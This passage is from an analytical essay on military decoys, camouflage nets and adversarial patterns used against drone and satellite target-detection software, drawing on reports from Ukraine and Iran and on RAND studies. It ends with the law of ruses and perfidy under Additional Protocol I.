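| M777 howitzer, Metinvest | about £800 | about 30 minutes | Metinvest, in the NZ Herald |
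| Patriot | about $10,000 | – | Online.UA, after The Telegraph |
| Inflatable vehicle, Inflatech | tens of thousands of dollars | – | Sandboxx |
| Inflatable aircraft, Chinese | from a few hundred dollars | – | El Español, after The Telegraph |

Inflatable decoys vary widely in price, probably because the cheapest only have to look like the real equipment. Robitaille (2025), in a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, puts the price of conventional military decoys at €30,000 to €150,000. A very good decoy may fool a thermal camera that a plywood one would not, but for €30,000 an army could put out more than 50 of the volunteers' wooden howitzers.

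### Strikes on dummies in Ukraine

Almost all reports of successful decoys come from people who gain from them. In 2022 a senior Ukrainian official, speaking anonymously, told The Washington Post that wooden copies of HIMARS, the American rocket launcher, had drawn at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles* reports that Russian drones detected the dummies and sent their locations to ships in the Black Sea, which fired the missiles.

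Metinvest told CNN that Russian forces had targeted hundreds of its dummies, often almost as soon as they appeared (Bell, Tarasova and Bairin, *True to life but without the price tag*). That is hard to reconcile with a total of a little over 250 unless the Russians attacked nearly all of them or attacked some more than once. They could have attacked some repeatedly, since crews can retrieve and repair the metal frames. Still, the company has a reason to round the number up, and nobody outside it has published a count.

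One Metinvest case has better support because the evidence comes from a Russian video, which showed a precision strike on what it presented as a valuable Ukrainian P-18 radar. Militarnyi's *Invaders spend precision ammunition on Ukrainian weapon mock-ups* reports that the target was a dummy at the edge of a village 55 km behind the front.

Other cases rest on conflicting claims. In August 2024 Russia said it had lost sight of an M270 rocket launcher in Sumy region, found it again among trees and destroyed it. According to Kyiv Post, a Czech blogger said the $3 million Iskander missile had hit an Inflatech inflatable instead. If the blogger is right, the Russians were looking for a real M270 they had seen fire, so they had good reason to think the inflatable was real.

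Dummy tanks have attracted small attack drones too. A wooden Leopard 2A4 under a camouflage net drew a Russian Lancet in Donetsk region in 2024, according to a Euromaidan Press summary of a *Forbes* article. The net may have made the dummy more convincing, since crews hide real tanks under nets too.

None of these reports gives the number of dummies that Russian forces saw and ignored, so nobody can calculate q from them. Strike videos show that a decoy can work but leave out the decoys that were never attacked. The US Army's field manual on camouflage, which Robitaille quotes, refers to American studies from the 1980s and 1990s that compared attacks with and without concealment. They found that concealment "greatly reduced correct target attacks", particularly when it included decoys. Chinese military sources claim that decoys can increase the survival of forces by up to 40%. The American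 studies are better evidence than strike videos, but they predate modern detectors.

### Dummy Patriots and their crews

Ukraine protects its few Patriot batteries with dummies made from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. Two American air defence officers who deployed to support the group that coordinates aid to Ukraine describe the method in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A battery has several large parts, including a radar, launchers and a generator, so a dummy has to imitate them in a believable arrangement. A team stays nearby and moves the pieces around, as a real crew would. After a strike, people tend to the wreckage, which encourages the Russians to believe they hit something real.

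The real batteries keep their radars off much of the time, which helps the dummies pass as real. If the real ones transmitted constantly, Russian electronic reconnaissance could pick out the dummies by their silence.

The officers argue that a decoy only needs medium quality. Jamming and air defences have pushed both armies towards cheap reconnaissance drones with low-resolution video, so a dummy that looks right from the height at which they fly is good enough. The Russians may recognise it later in the strike footage, for example because the interceptors are wooden, but by then the real battery has had time to fire or move. Fooling a force with clear video and several sensors over the same site would take a better dummy, although the officers expect jamming and limited computing power to hamper stronger opponents as well.

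They also point to Russian officials' claims to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still using them. Decoys probably account for some of the excess, but propaganda and double counting could explain all of it. According to NV's *How Ukraine misleads Russian troops with decoy weapons* (2023), Russia had also reported shooting down 70 Su-25 jets, more than Ukraine had before the war. Inflatable jets on airfields can't explain that claim, because it concerns aircraft in flight.

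In July 2024, an Iskander missile struck what Russia said were two Patriot launchers and a radar near the port of Yuzhne. Russia published a video of the strike, and the commander of Ukraine's air force replied that the targets were decoys. A single case like this can be hard to settle, because Ukraine would have reason to call the targets decoys even if it had lost a real battery.

Decoys can also exaggerate an army's strength. Britain has sent Ukraine flat-pack models of air defence systems and tanks, partly to make it seem that Ukraine has received more British weapons than it has, according to *UK sends "Ikea-style" mock-ups of weapons to Ukraine to fool Russians* (Kostina, 2025).

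### Painted aircraft

The cheapest dummy is a picture of an aircraft on the ground. In 2023 satellite images showed silhouettes of two Tu-95MS bombers on parking spots at Engels, near a real bomber with tyres on it. Fighter-sized silhouettes had been seen earlier at the Yeisk air base. Militarnyi's *Russians draw Tu-95MS strategic bombers at Engels air base* argues that such a picture works only in a low-resolution image taken from directly above. It looks distorted from any other angle, it casts no shadow, and radar satellites would not detect an aircraft at all.

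A detector searching low-resolution satellite pictures might well mistake a silhouette for a real aircraft, since an aircraft seen from above is mostly outline. No published test shows whether any detector has done so. Developers could add a shadow check fairly easily, because the date and time of the picture give the sun's position and therefore the side where the shadow should fall.

Claims about painted aircraft appeared again during the 2026 war in Iran, where reliable evidence is even scarcer. On 4 March the Israeli military published an infrared video of a strike on an Mi-17 helicopter, and some viewers argued that the helicopter was a drawing because its rotor blades looked the same after the explosion. NDTV reports that others thought the movement of the smoke showed a real target. SeeCheck's fact check *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* found no official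 confirmation that the helicopter was a decoy, and found that a widely shared image of painted aircraft was made with AI.

Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* rejects the claim that Iran had confirmed a viral picture of painted decoys. However, VietNamNet's *Iran tiết lộ chiêu thức mới nhằm đánh lừa máy bay Mỹ* reports that the Iranian news agency WANA claimed paintings had fooled the attackers while the real jets were underground. WANA quoted unnamed Iranian sources, so this is Iran's account of its own success. Iran may have painted aircraft on its runways, but the public evidence does not establish that anyone bombed them by mistake.

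### Dummy launchers in Iran

The evidence for dummy missile launchers in Iran is stronger because it comes from the side that attacked them. Daily News Egypt's *Iran rehabilitates missile sites within hours of strikes, US intelligence says* reports that American intelligence officials were unsure how many of the destroyed launchers were real. The Pentagon had reported strikes on more than 11,000 targets in five weeks, and i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* adds that analysts believed many of the sites had contained dummies. Officials have no obvious reason to invent a doubt that makes their own campaign look less successful.

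Both reports and The Week's *Iran repairs bombed missile launchers, silos in just hours* (2026) appear to draw on the same intelligence assessments, so they should count as one source. None gives a number of decoys. Iran also dug out buried launchers and returned them to use within hours, so a launcher that fires after a strike may have been repaired and does not prove that the strike hit a decoy.

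Uncertainty about how many strikes were wasted helps Iran. If an air force strikes 100 apparent launchers and knows only that between a quarter and two thirds of the strikes were wasted, it has destroyed between 33 and 75 real ones. Its commanders must plan for the launchers that may be left, and uncertainty about the original total makes that number even harder to estimate. CNN reported earlier that about half of the launchers had survived.

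*Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026), from Iranian state television's Press TV, examined American strike footage and described attacks on empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys as evidence that the United States had run out of targets. Even if the crates were empty, they were not necessarily decoys, because an attacker can choose a poor target without being deceived.

None of these reports says how the Americans found the sites. US forces used Maven heavily in this war, so its detectors may have flagged some of the dummy launchers as targets, but satellite analysts, intercepted messages or old target lists could have led to the same mistakes.

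### How observers expose a dummy

Close up, the soft edges of inflatables can give them away. Ukrainian drone footage in 2023 showed a group of dummy Russian T-72s in a field, their turrets and hulls visibly puffy despite a light cover of branches. Poor placement also gives decoys away. Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine* criticises a Russian dummy that stood alone in the open with hardly any cover. In 1999 the Serbian army put some inflatable bridges where there were no roads, according to Robitaille.

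A decoy's surroundings can be more useful to an analyst than the decoy itself. A detector usually labels a decoy bridge in an empty field as a bridge, because it mainly judges the object inside the bounding box. An analyst with a map would question why a bridge was there. Software could make the same check by comparing detections with road data in a further step after the detector runs.

A warm pad inside an inflatable can produce a bright spot on a thermal camera, but a real tank's heat changes over time. The engine deck warms and cools over hours, the tracks warm after driving, and the hull warms in the sun. Robitaille notes that decoys often fail to produce heat that is consistent or varied enough to convince advanced sensors. One thermal image may not reveal this, but several taken through the night probably would.

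Radar satellites record microwaves that bounce back from the ground, and the reflection depends on a target's material, angles and internal structure. Cloth and wood reflect much less than steel, so an inflatable that looks convincing in a photograph may not resemble the real equipment on radar. Makers can add metal, but the reflections also have to come from the same places as they would on the real equipment.

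In June 2026 the Danish armed forces tested decoys and concealment against radar satellites belonging to ICEYE, a Finnish company. Some of the decoys were metal and designed to reflect radar like the equipment they imitated. ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* says the company could tell these decoys from real equipment because of image quality, repeated passes at different beam angles, and target-recognition software. A Danish general praised the results. But ICEYE sells the satellites and the software, and its account does not report how many decoys it recognised or how many real vehicles it mistook for decoys.

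Missing tracks can give a decoy away, because a real tank leaves deep ruts and an inflatable carried by two people does not. A dummy also becomes suspicious if it stays in one place for days while the fighting moves on. Makers have responded with mobile dummies. TEMERLAND, a Kyiv company, is developing dummy tanks on civilian trucks, according to the Forbes summary. The trucks' tyres would still leave the wrong tracks, but the difference may be hard to see from a high-flying drone.

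**Repeated looks.** The attacker in the starting case could strike only targets that the same detector accepts on two passes. If the detector's errors on the two passes are independent, r falls to 0.36 and q to 0.09. A third of the strikes are then wasted instead of half, but the attacker hits an average of only 3.6 launchers instead of 6. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a dummy that looks like a launcher on the first pass will look much the same on the second. The real launcher may also have driven away between passes.

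A check with another sensor works better because it tests a different property of the target. In an invented example, radar confirms 90% of the real launchers that the camera found and only 20% of the plywood ones. The attacker then hits 5.4 launchers and 1.2 decoys, wasting 18% of the strikes. A decoy that deceives several sensors can therefore justify a much higher price.

Hyperspectral cameras, which divide light into hundreds of narrow bands, can identify the material of a surface. Paint that matches a tank's colour to the eye may not match it in every band. Robitaille considers these cameras a serious threat to decoys but notes that they are still experimental and too expensive for wide use on drones.

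An army can also exploit the enemy's ability to find dummies. A brigade in Ukraine exposed a Russian dummy of a Kozerog mobile launcher in early December 2026. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reports that Russian troops leave such dummies in easy view near well-hidden real weapons. After Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone crews search for the gun and find the dummy first. In another case, the Russians disguised a wrecked tank as the one that had fired, while the working tank stood in a shelter nearby.

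A dummy draws attention away from a real weapon only if the searcher stops looking after finding a plausible target. A detector examines the whole image however many targets it has already found, so the dummy does not distract it. A net or shelter must keep the real weapon's detection score below the threshold. An analyst who sees only the detector's boxes could still be fooled if the detector marks the dummy and misses the real weapon.

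### People or software

The cases from Ukraine are evidence that people were fooled, or were at least willing to risk firing at a decoy. In the HIMARS account, drones sent back pictures and a crew fired. No published account of a strike on a dummy there describes a detector proposing the target. Miller (2026), in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones*, raises the possibility that AI could mistake a mannequin for a soldier, but does not report that this has happened.

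The clearest public case of software reporting a dummy is still the tank that Maven picked out in the 2020 exercise. It is weak evidence about decoys in war because accounts disagree about whether the tank was inflatable, and q can't be estimated from a single detection.

Édouard Maurin fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, mostly electronic ones. In January 2025 Maurin pretended over the radio to be calling from a trench, and two minutes later Russian soldiers came out to check it. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), Maurin argues that armies should now aim such deception at the software that sorts targets as well as at commanders. Maurin calls this "my proposal, not an observed result", despite having a commercial interest in claiming more.

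Maurin expects a new decoy to work best when the enemy first meets it, because developers can then train software on confirmed examples. Paint has the same weakness, but decoys may stay useful for longer. A detector trained to reject a good copy risks rejecting the real object too, while training it to recognize zebra stripes does little harm to its performance.

Armies could measure this in peacetime by parking real launchers and dummies on the same ground, filming both from the same drone at several heights, running a few detectors on the video and publishing r and q for each. The Danish exercise was probably close to such a test for radar. For ordinary cameras, makers of decoys and makers of detectors have both published confident descriptions without the two rates needed to compare them.

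The answer also matters for decoys that fail. United24 Media reports that Talanov considers a dummy useful even when a drone operator suspects it, because doubt slows the decision. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, quoted by El Español, says that Russian dummies are meant to make Ukraine use intelligence resources to check each target. An analyst may need several minutes and a second drone flight to reject a plywood gun. Software that could reject it reliably would need a fraction of a second, which would remove most of that delay. If the software only marked the gun as doubtful, the analyst would still have to check it.

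## Patterns, nets and decoys compared

An army protecting trucks and launchers from automated reconnaissance must divide its money and labour among patterns, nets and decoys. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues at RAND advised the Pentagon that adversarial patterns for hiding objects threatened its systems less than academic research implied. They argued that an enemy would need knowledge it could rarely get, and that ordinary techniques were often cheaper, more practical and more effective.

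### What RAND's advice rests on

Zhang and colleagues imagined American forces searching for one valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted radio signals. Software analyses all three, and people check what it reports. The enemy cannot break into American networks, so it has to change physical objects or the signals it transmits. The researchers studied only hiding and left decoys to future work.

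The researchers' main camera example was the desert test, in which the printed patches failed. They also measured how much an enemy needs to know, using a simple classifier of everyday pictures 32 pixels wide that was 73% accurate when not under attack.

| What the enemy knew about the classifier | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Its training pictures and its design | 10% |
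| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training pictures only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

This result does not support the argument that an enemy's lack of knowledge is a barrier, because an enemy who knew nothing about the classifier did only 10 points worse than one who knew everything. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the pictures were so uniform that any stand-in classifier came out much like the original. They also changed every pixel digitally, which can't be done with paint on a real vehicle. Their argument therefore rests on their judgement that a good stand-in for a military detector would be hard to build.

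Corner reflectors are small metal shapes that return a very strong radar echo. In a simulation, placing them on vehicles cut a detector's mAP from 0.57 to 0.32, but retraining brought it back to 0.56. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, which may prompt the enemy to send a camera for a closer look.

Only the sound test compared an adversarial method with ordinary ones. Software that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on Mandarin recordings. The adversarial method, computed noise, lowered that to 70%, while plain static lowered it to 56% and a reduced sampling rate to 32%. The comparison put the computed noise at a disadvantage, because the method targets software that transcribes speech, not software that identifies speakers. Zhang and colleagues did not test a net, so their claim that ordinary techniques are often more effective is plausible but untested for vehicles.

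They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that other researchers had picked their best examples. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, a study of attacks against traffic-sign recognition, Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's research centre propose making reproducibility a standard check. They ask whether somebody else can repeat an attack from its published description or code, and whether it would work outside the laboratory. Most of the patterns for vehicles and aircraft have not passed the check for use outside the laboratory.

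### Looking more than once

Even a very good pattern may not hide a moving vehicle for long. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if a pattern hid the vehicle in 99% of video frames, a detector running at 30 frames per second would still find it once every 3.3 seconds on average. They thought this was enough for software to track the vehicle accurately. The calculation assumes that the detector's errors in different frames are independent.

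If a weaker pattern hides an object in 80% of looks, and the looks are independent, the chance that the object stays hidden through five looks is 33% (0.8⁵). Through ten looks it is 11%.

Real looks are not independent, because two neighbouring frames show the same truck from nearly the same angle in the same light, and the same detector processes both. A detector that misses the truck in one frame will probably miss it in the next, so the truck stays hidden for longer than the simple multiplication predicts.

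Suppose that on half of all flights the light and angle suit the pattern, and the pattern hides the truck in every look. On the other half, it hides the truck in 60% of looks. The average is still 80%.

| Number of looks | Independent looks | Half the flights suit the pattern | Every look gives the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 54% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 50% | 80% |

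A searcher can overcome an adversarial pattern by looking from different directions. If the pattern always hides a truck from four directions out of five and never from the fifth, it works in 80% of looks from random directions. But a drone that circles and looks once from each direction will find the truck every time.

The calculation also assumes that an operator acts on a single detection. An operator who gets many false detections may wait for a second. The truck's chance of escaping then rises to 74% over five looks and 38% over ten, if the looks are independent.

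A launcher parked for a week is seen at different hours, in different weather and from different aircraft, so the independent column is more accurate for it. Successive looks at a truck under attack for 20 seconds are nearly identical. This suggests that patterns should suit moving trucks better than parked launchers. Zhang and colleagues concluded the opposite because they expected an effective pattern to be too large for anything that moves.

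### RAND's advice in 2026

The size problem depends on distance. RAND's scenario had aircraft at 25,000 feet looking at targets up to 250 km away. Ukraine's Hornet drones fly all the way to the truck, so a pattern on its roof fills more pixels as the drone approaches. This gives a small pattern a chance it would not have against a satellite, but only briefly, because the operator may already have chosen the truck by then.

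Learning enough about an enemy detector to design a pattern against it has also become easier. Many detectors are now built from models that anyone can download, and in the *ARMOR* study a patch computed on such a model still worked against the detector built from it. The enemy can also recover detectors from downed drones. Ukrainian forces used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months. If one in 200 came down with its memory readable, Russian engineers would have at least 50 copies to study, although encryption might stop them and later updates would make the copies obsolete.

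A pattern designed to fool one detector still does not reliably fool an unrelated one, and small detectors do not seem to be consistently easier to fool. In the Xi'an benchmark, patches on the aircraft worked worse against the smallest YOLOv5 than against the largest, but patches beside the aircraft worked better against the smallest.

RAND's recommended defences suit large systems. Zhang and colleagues wanted separate models for targets at different scales, and another program to combine cameras, radar and signals. Maven has the computing power and data for this, but a $500 drone with a camera and a small processor does not. Retraining either kind of system costs less than it did in 2022, because developers can now use an image model to add a new disguise to old photographs.

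The advice therefore still holds well for satellites and high-flying aircraft, but less well for cheap attack drones. Nobody has published a field test against such a drone. DARPA's SABER exercises may provide one if DARPA releases the results.

### The case for investing in patterns

Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar at the Asser Institute in The Hague, makes the economic case for such methods in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. He argues that a weaker army could use them without AI weapons of its own, needing only a printer and some talented engineers. They might succeed even if they hide little, because an opponent that loses faith in its software may withdraw it. However, his examples are laboratory demonstrations and invented scenarios, so he explains why a working pattern would be valuable but does not establish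 that one exists.

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, partly agrees with RAND. Its committee found that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against properly protected systems. But it warned that an enemy can build an attack on an accessible model and transfer it to the real one, and that defences trained on known attacks do not stop new ones. It asked for research on enemies who rely on camouflage and concealment without ever breaking into a network. This is a stronger reason to study adversarial patterns for defence than to paint them on trucks.

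The best argument for using adversarial patterns is that the enemy may not notice the attack. Zhang and colleagues concede that this puts a detector's owner at a disadvantage, because missed detections leave nothing on the screen. They expected developers to need days to weeks to prepare a countermeasure and hours to install it, but the time needed to discover the attack would depend on luck and spot checks. Russia's striped trucks became public knowledge within days because people photographed them. A pattern that looked like ordinary camouflage might work for months.

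The army using the pattern also has trouble telling whether it works. A crew can test a net by flying its own drone overhead and looking at the video, but it cannot run the enemy's detector to test a pattern. If no drone attacks its truck, the crew does not know whether the pattern worked or no drone passed, so an army could keep using an ineffective pattern for a long time.

### Cost against effect

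| | Adversarial patterns | Nets | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the enemy's model | The exact model or a close relative | None | None |
| Unit cost | Printing or paint, plus computing (about 30 hours on one graphics card for a patch in the Dutch study) and testing | Mesh, cloth and labour; multispectral covers cost more | From $30 for a dummy missile launcher to €150,000 for a conventional military decoy |
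| Sensors affected | Mostly visible light | Visible light; multispectral covers also affect infrared and radar | Visible light; better models also imitate heat and radar echoes |
| Effect on a human viewer | None, or makes the object easier to see; newer designs resemble camouflage | Hides the object or its type | Deceives people too, at least for a time |
| Time until countered | Days to weeks after the enemy notices, which may take months | Long; retraining recovered about half of the detector's loss in one study | Long for the method, but observers can expose a single dummy within hours or days |
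| Quality of evidence | Many digital tests, few outdoor ones, no confirmed use in war | Long use against people, one good test against a detector | Many reports from war, mostly from interested parties; nobody has measured how often dummies succeed |

Most of a pattern's cost is in developing it, so the daily cost per vehicle depends on how many vehicles use the pattern and how long it works. Suppose an army spends $200,000 developing a pattern and $200 applying it to each of 1,000 trucks. If the pattern works for 30 days, it costs about $13 per truck per day, while a $500 net that lasts six months costs about $3. If the enemy takes six months to notice the pattern, its cost falls to about $2 per truck per day. If only 50 trucks use the pattern and it works for 30 days, it costs $140 per truck per day.

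These costs are small compared with the losses, so whether a pattern raises or lowers losses, and by how much, matters much more than the cost of its materials. If a truck costs $100,000 and has a 0.5% chance of destruction each day, the expected loss is $500 per day. A $13 pattern pays for itself in a day if it prevents 3% of that day's loss. But a bright pattern also makes the truck easier for people to see, and if that raises losses by more than the pattern prevents, the pattern is not worth using even if it is free.

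Crews cannot drive under a loose net, but a pattern or a coat of paint stays on a moving vehicle. The practical case for patterns is therefore strongest for vehicles on the road, where nets are least useful and cheap drones now find many of their targets.

### Using the methods together

An army can put nets over its real launchers and leave dummies nearby. In the earlier decoy calculation, halving the attacker's chance of finding a real launcher raised the share of strikes wasted on dummies from half to two thirds.

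However, nets can reveal which launchers are real. If only the real launchers have nets, an attacker who notices this will strike only those. Putting nets over the dummies as well removes the clue but makes the dummies harder to find. If nets also halve the chance that the attacker accepts a dummy as a target, the share of missiles wasted falls back to half. The army saves the same number of launchers but draws fewer missiles onto dummies. A sensible compromise is to hide the dummies a little less well than the real weapons. Russian troops do something similar when they leave dummy Kozerog launchers in easy view.

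A pattern adds little under a net, since the net covers it. Pairing a pattern with dummies makes more sense, because the software draws boxes around the dummies and the analyst sees nothing obviously missing. This works only while the analyst depends on the software, and it fails if another sensor records the launcher's heat or radar echo.

Combining sensors is difficult, as Zhang and colleagues show with a road accident. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona at night. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. Its software changed her label at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it could not predict her path. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. Zhang and colleagues recommend software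 that keeps following an object whatever its current label. Without such software, a disguise that only makes the label keep changing could hide a truck from a system with several good sensors.

### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, allows ruses of war and names camouflage and decoys as examples. Nets, dummy launchers and patterns that merely hide a vehicle are therefore lawful in themselves. The article also forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Velenczei (2025) explains in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* that an army may confuse its enemy, but may not invite the enemy to trust in legal protection and then betray that trust to do harm. The treaty lists feigning civilian status as an example of perfidy. According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, customary law also applies the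 ban in civil wars.

If a pattern makes a detector label a tank as a school bus and the tank only drives past, its crew has not broken Article 37, because they have not killed, injured or captured anyone. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, calls this "simple perfidy" and considers it undesirable because it weakens the protection of real civilians. States also disagree about how much harm a deception must cause for the ban to apply. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, quotes the American law-of-war manual, under which such deception may be lawful if its purpose is to capture enemy personnel.

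If the tank uses its disguise to get close and opens fire, lawyers have to decide whether deceiving a machine can count as perfidy, which involves betraying an enemy's trust. Price (2020) argues that perfidy requires human confidence, and tests the idea on an attacker who sends false updates to officials' pacemakers and later makes the devices malfunction. Kwik (2024) takes a similar view, arguing that software only executes its programming.

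Two years later, Kwik co-wrote an article with Samuel White and Velenczei that takes the opposite view. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) describes uncrewed vehicles that pose electronically as a medical convoy, get past the enemy's software and then release attack drones. The three argue that the software has in effect relied on the signal if it holds back a lawful strike, and that Article 37 already covers such a deliberate trick. Otherwise, an army that built its software more carefully to spare ambulances would be easier to attack, and armies would have a reason to make their software ignore signs of protection.

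The 2026 argument fits the rule's purpose better, but the older one is closer to its wording, which refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something. Often the dispute will not matter, because if an analyst sees the label "bus" and cancels the strike, the pattern has deceived a person. The question is harder when software discards buses before anyone looks, as a system built to save analysts' time might do.

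Intent also matters, and it depends partly on how engineers compute the pattern. A pattern that lowers the detector's estimate that any object is present works like camouflage, while one that pushes the detector towards the label "bus" feigns civilian status. Kwik makes this distinction but notes that the maker often cannot see the output of the enemy's detector. A tank crew may know only that drones ignore its tank, not that the software labels it a bus, so an intent to abuse civilian status would be hard to prove.

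A separate rule, Article 38, forbids improper use of protective emblems such as the red cross, even if no one is hurt. Neither rule clearly covers a pattern that contains no cross but makes software report one, and lawyers have not settled how to treat it.

### When deception redirects a strike

Hiding a truck seldom endangers civilians directly, but false targets can, because an attacker who fires at them hits whatever is there. Kwik writes that in the Second World War Britain fed Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Britain presumably did this to protect the real targets.

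Kwik would assign responsibility by what the maker of a pattern intended or could foresee. Someone who hands out bags that make an enemy's automatic gun fire on shoppers is attacking civilians, even though the enemy owns the gun. Someone who makes a drone waste shots on false targets in a town, without caring where they land, should also have to take an attacker's precautions if civilian deaths are foreseeable. This goes further than the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 expert statement of the law, which leaves those duties with the drone's owner if the pattern's maker foresaw indiscriminate fire but did not intend it.

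William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, is more cautious in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). He sees a strong argument that a defender who takes full control of a weapon and uses it becomes the attacker. He finds it difficult to call deflecting a weapon an attack if the defender doesn't aim it at anything else, and he expects many cases in between to be hard to classify. Kwik's rule protects civilians better, because the owner of a detector may have no way of spotting a pattern before it causes a strike. But the rule requires a crew to predict the mistakes of software they have never used.

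Article 58 requires each side, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas and to protect the civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations. Whatever its legal status, a decoy such as a plywood howitzer is meant to attract missiles, so placing it beside houses puts the residents in much the same danger as a real gun would.

Article 57 still requires those who plan a strike to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and under Article 51 this duty applies even when the other side has broken the rules. If Russian crews paint army trucks orange to pass as road machinery, Ukrainian operators must still check each orange truck.

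Investigators will find it hard to establish whether a pattern, a decoy or a software error caused a strike on civilians. Kwik notes that the army that owns the detector is probably the only party able to work out what went wrong. It also has a motive to blame the enemy's camouflage. Kwik therefore urges armies to keep records of how their systems perform. In a camouflage case, those records would need to include the video and the version of the detector that processed it, because a retrained detector may no longer make the same mistake.
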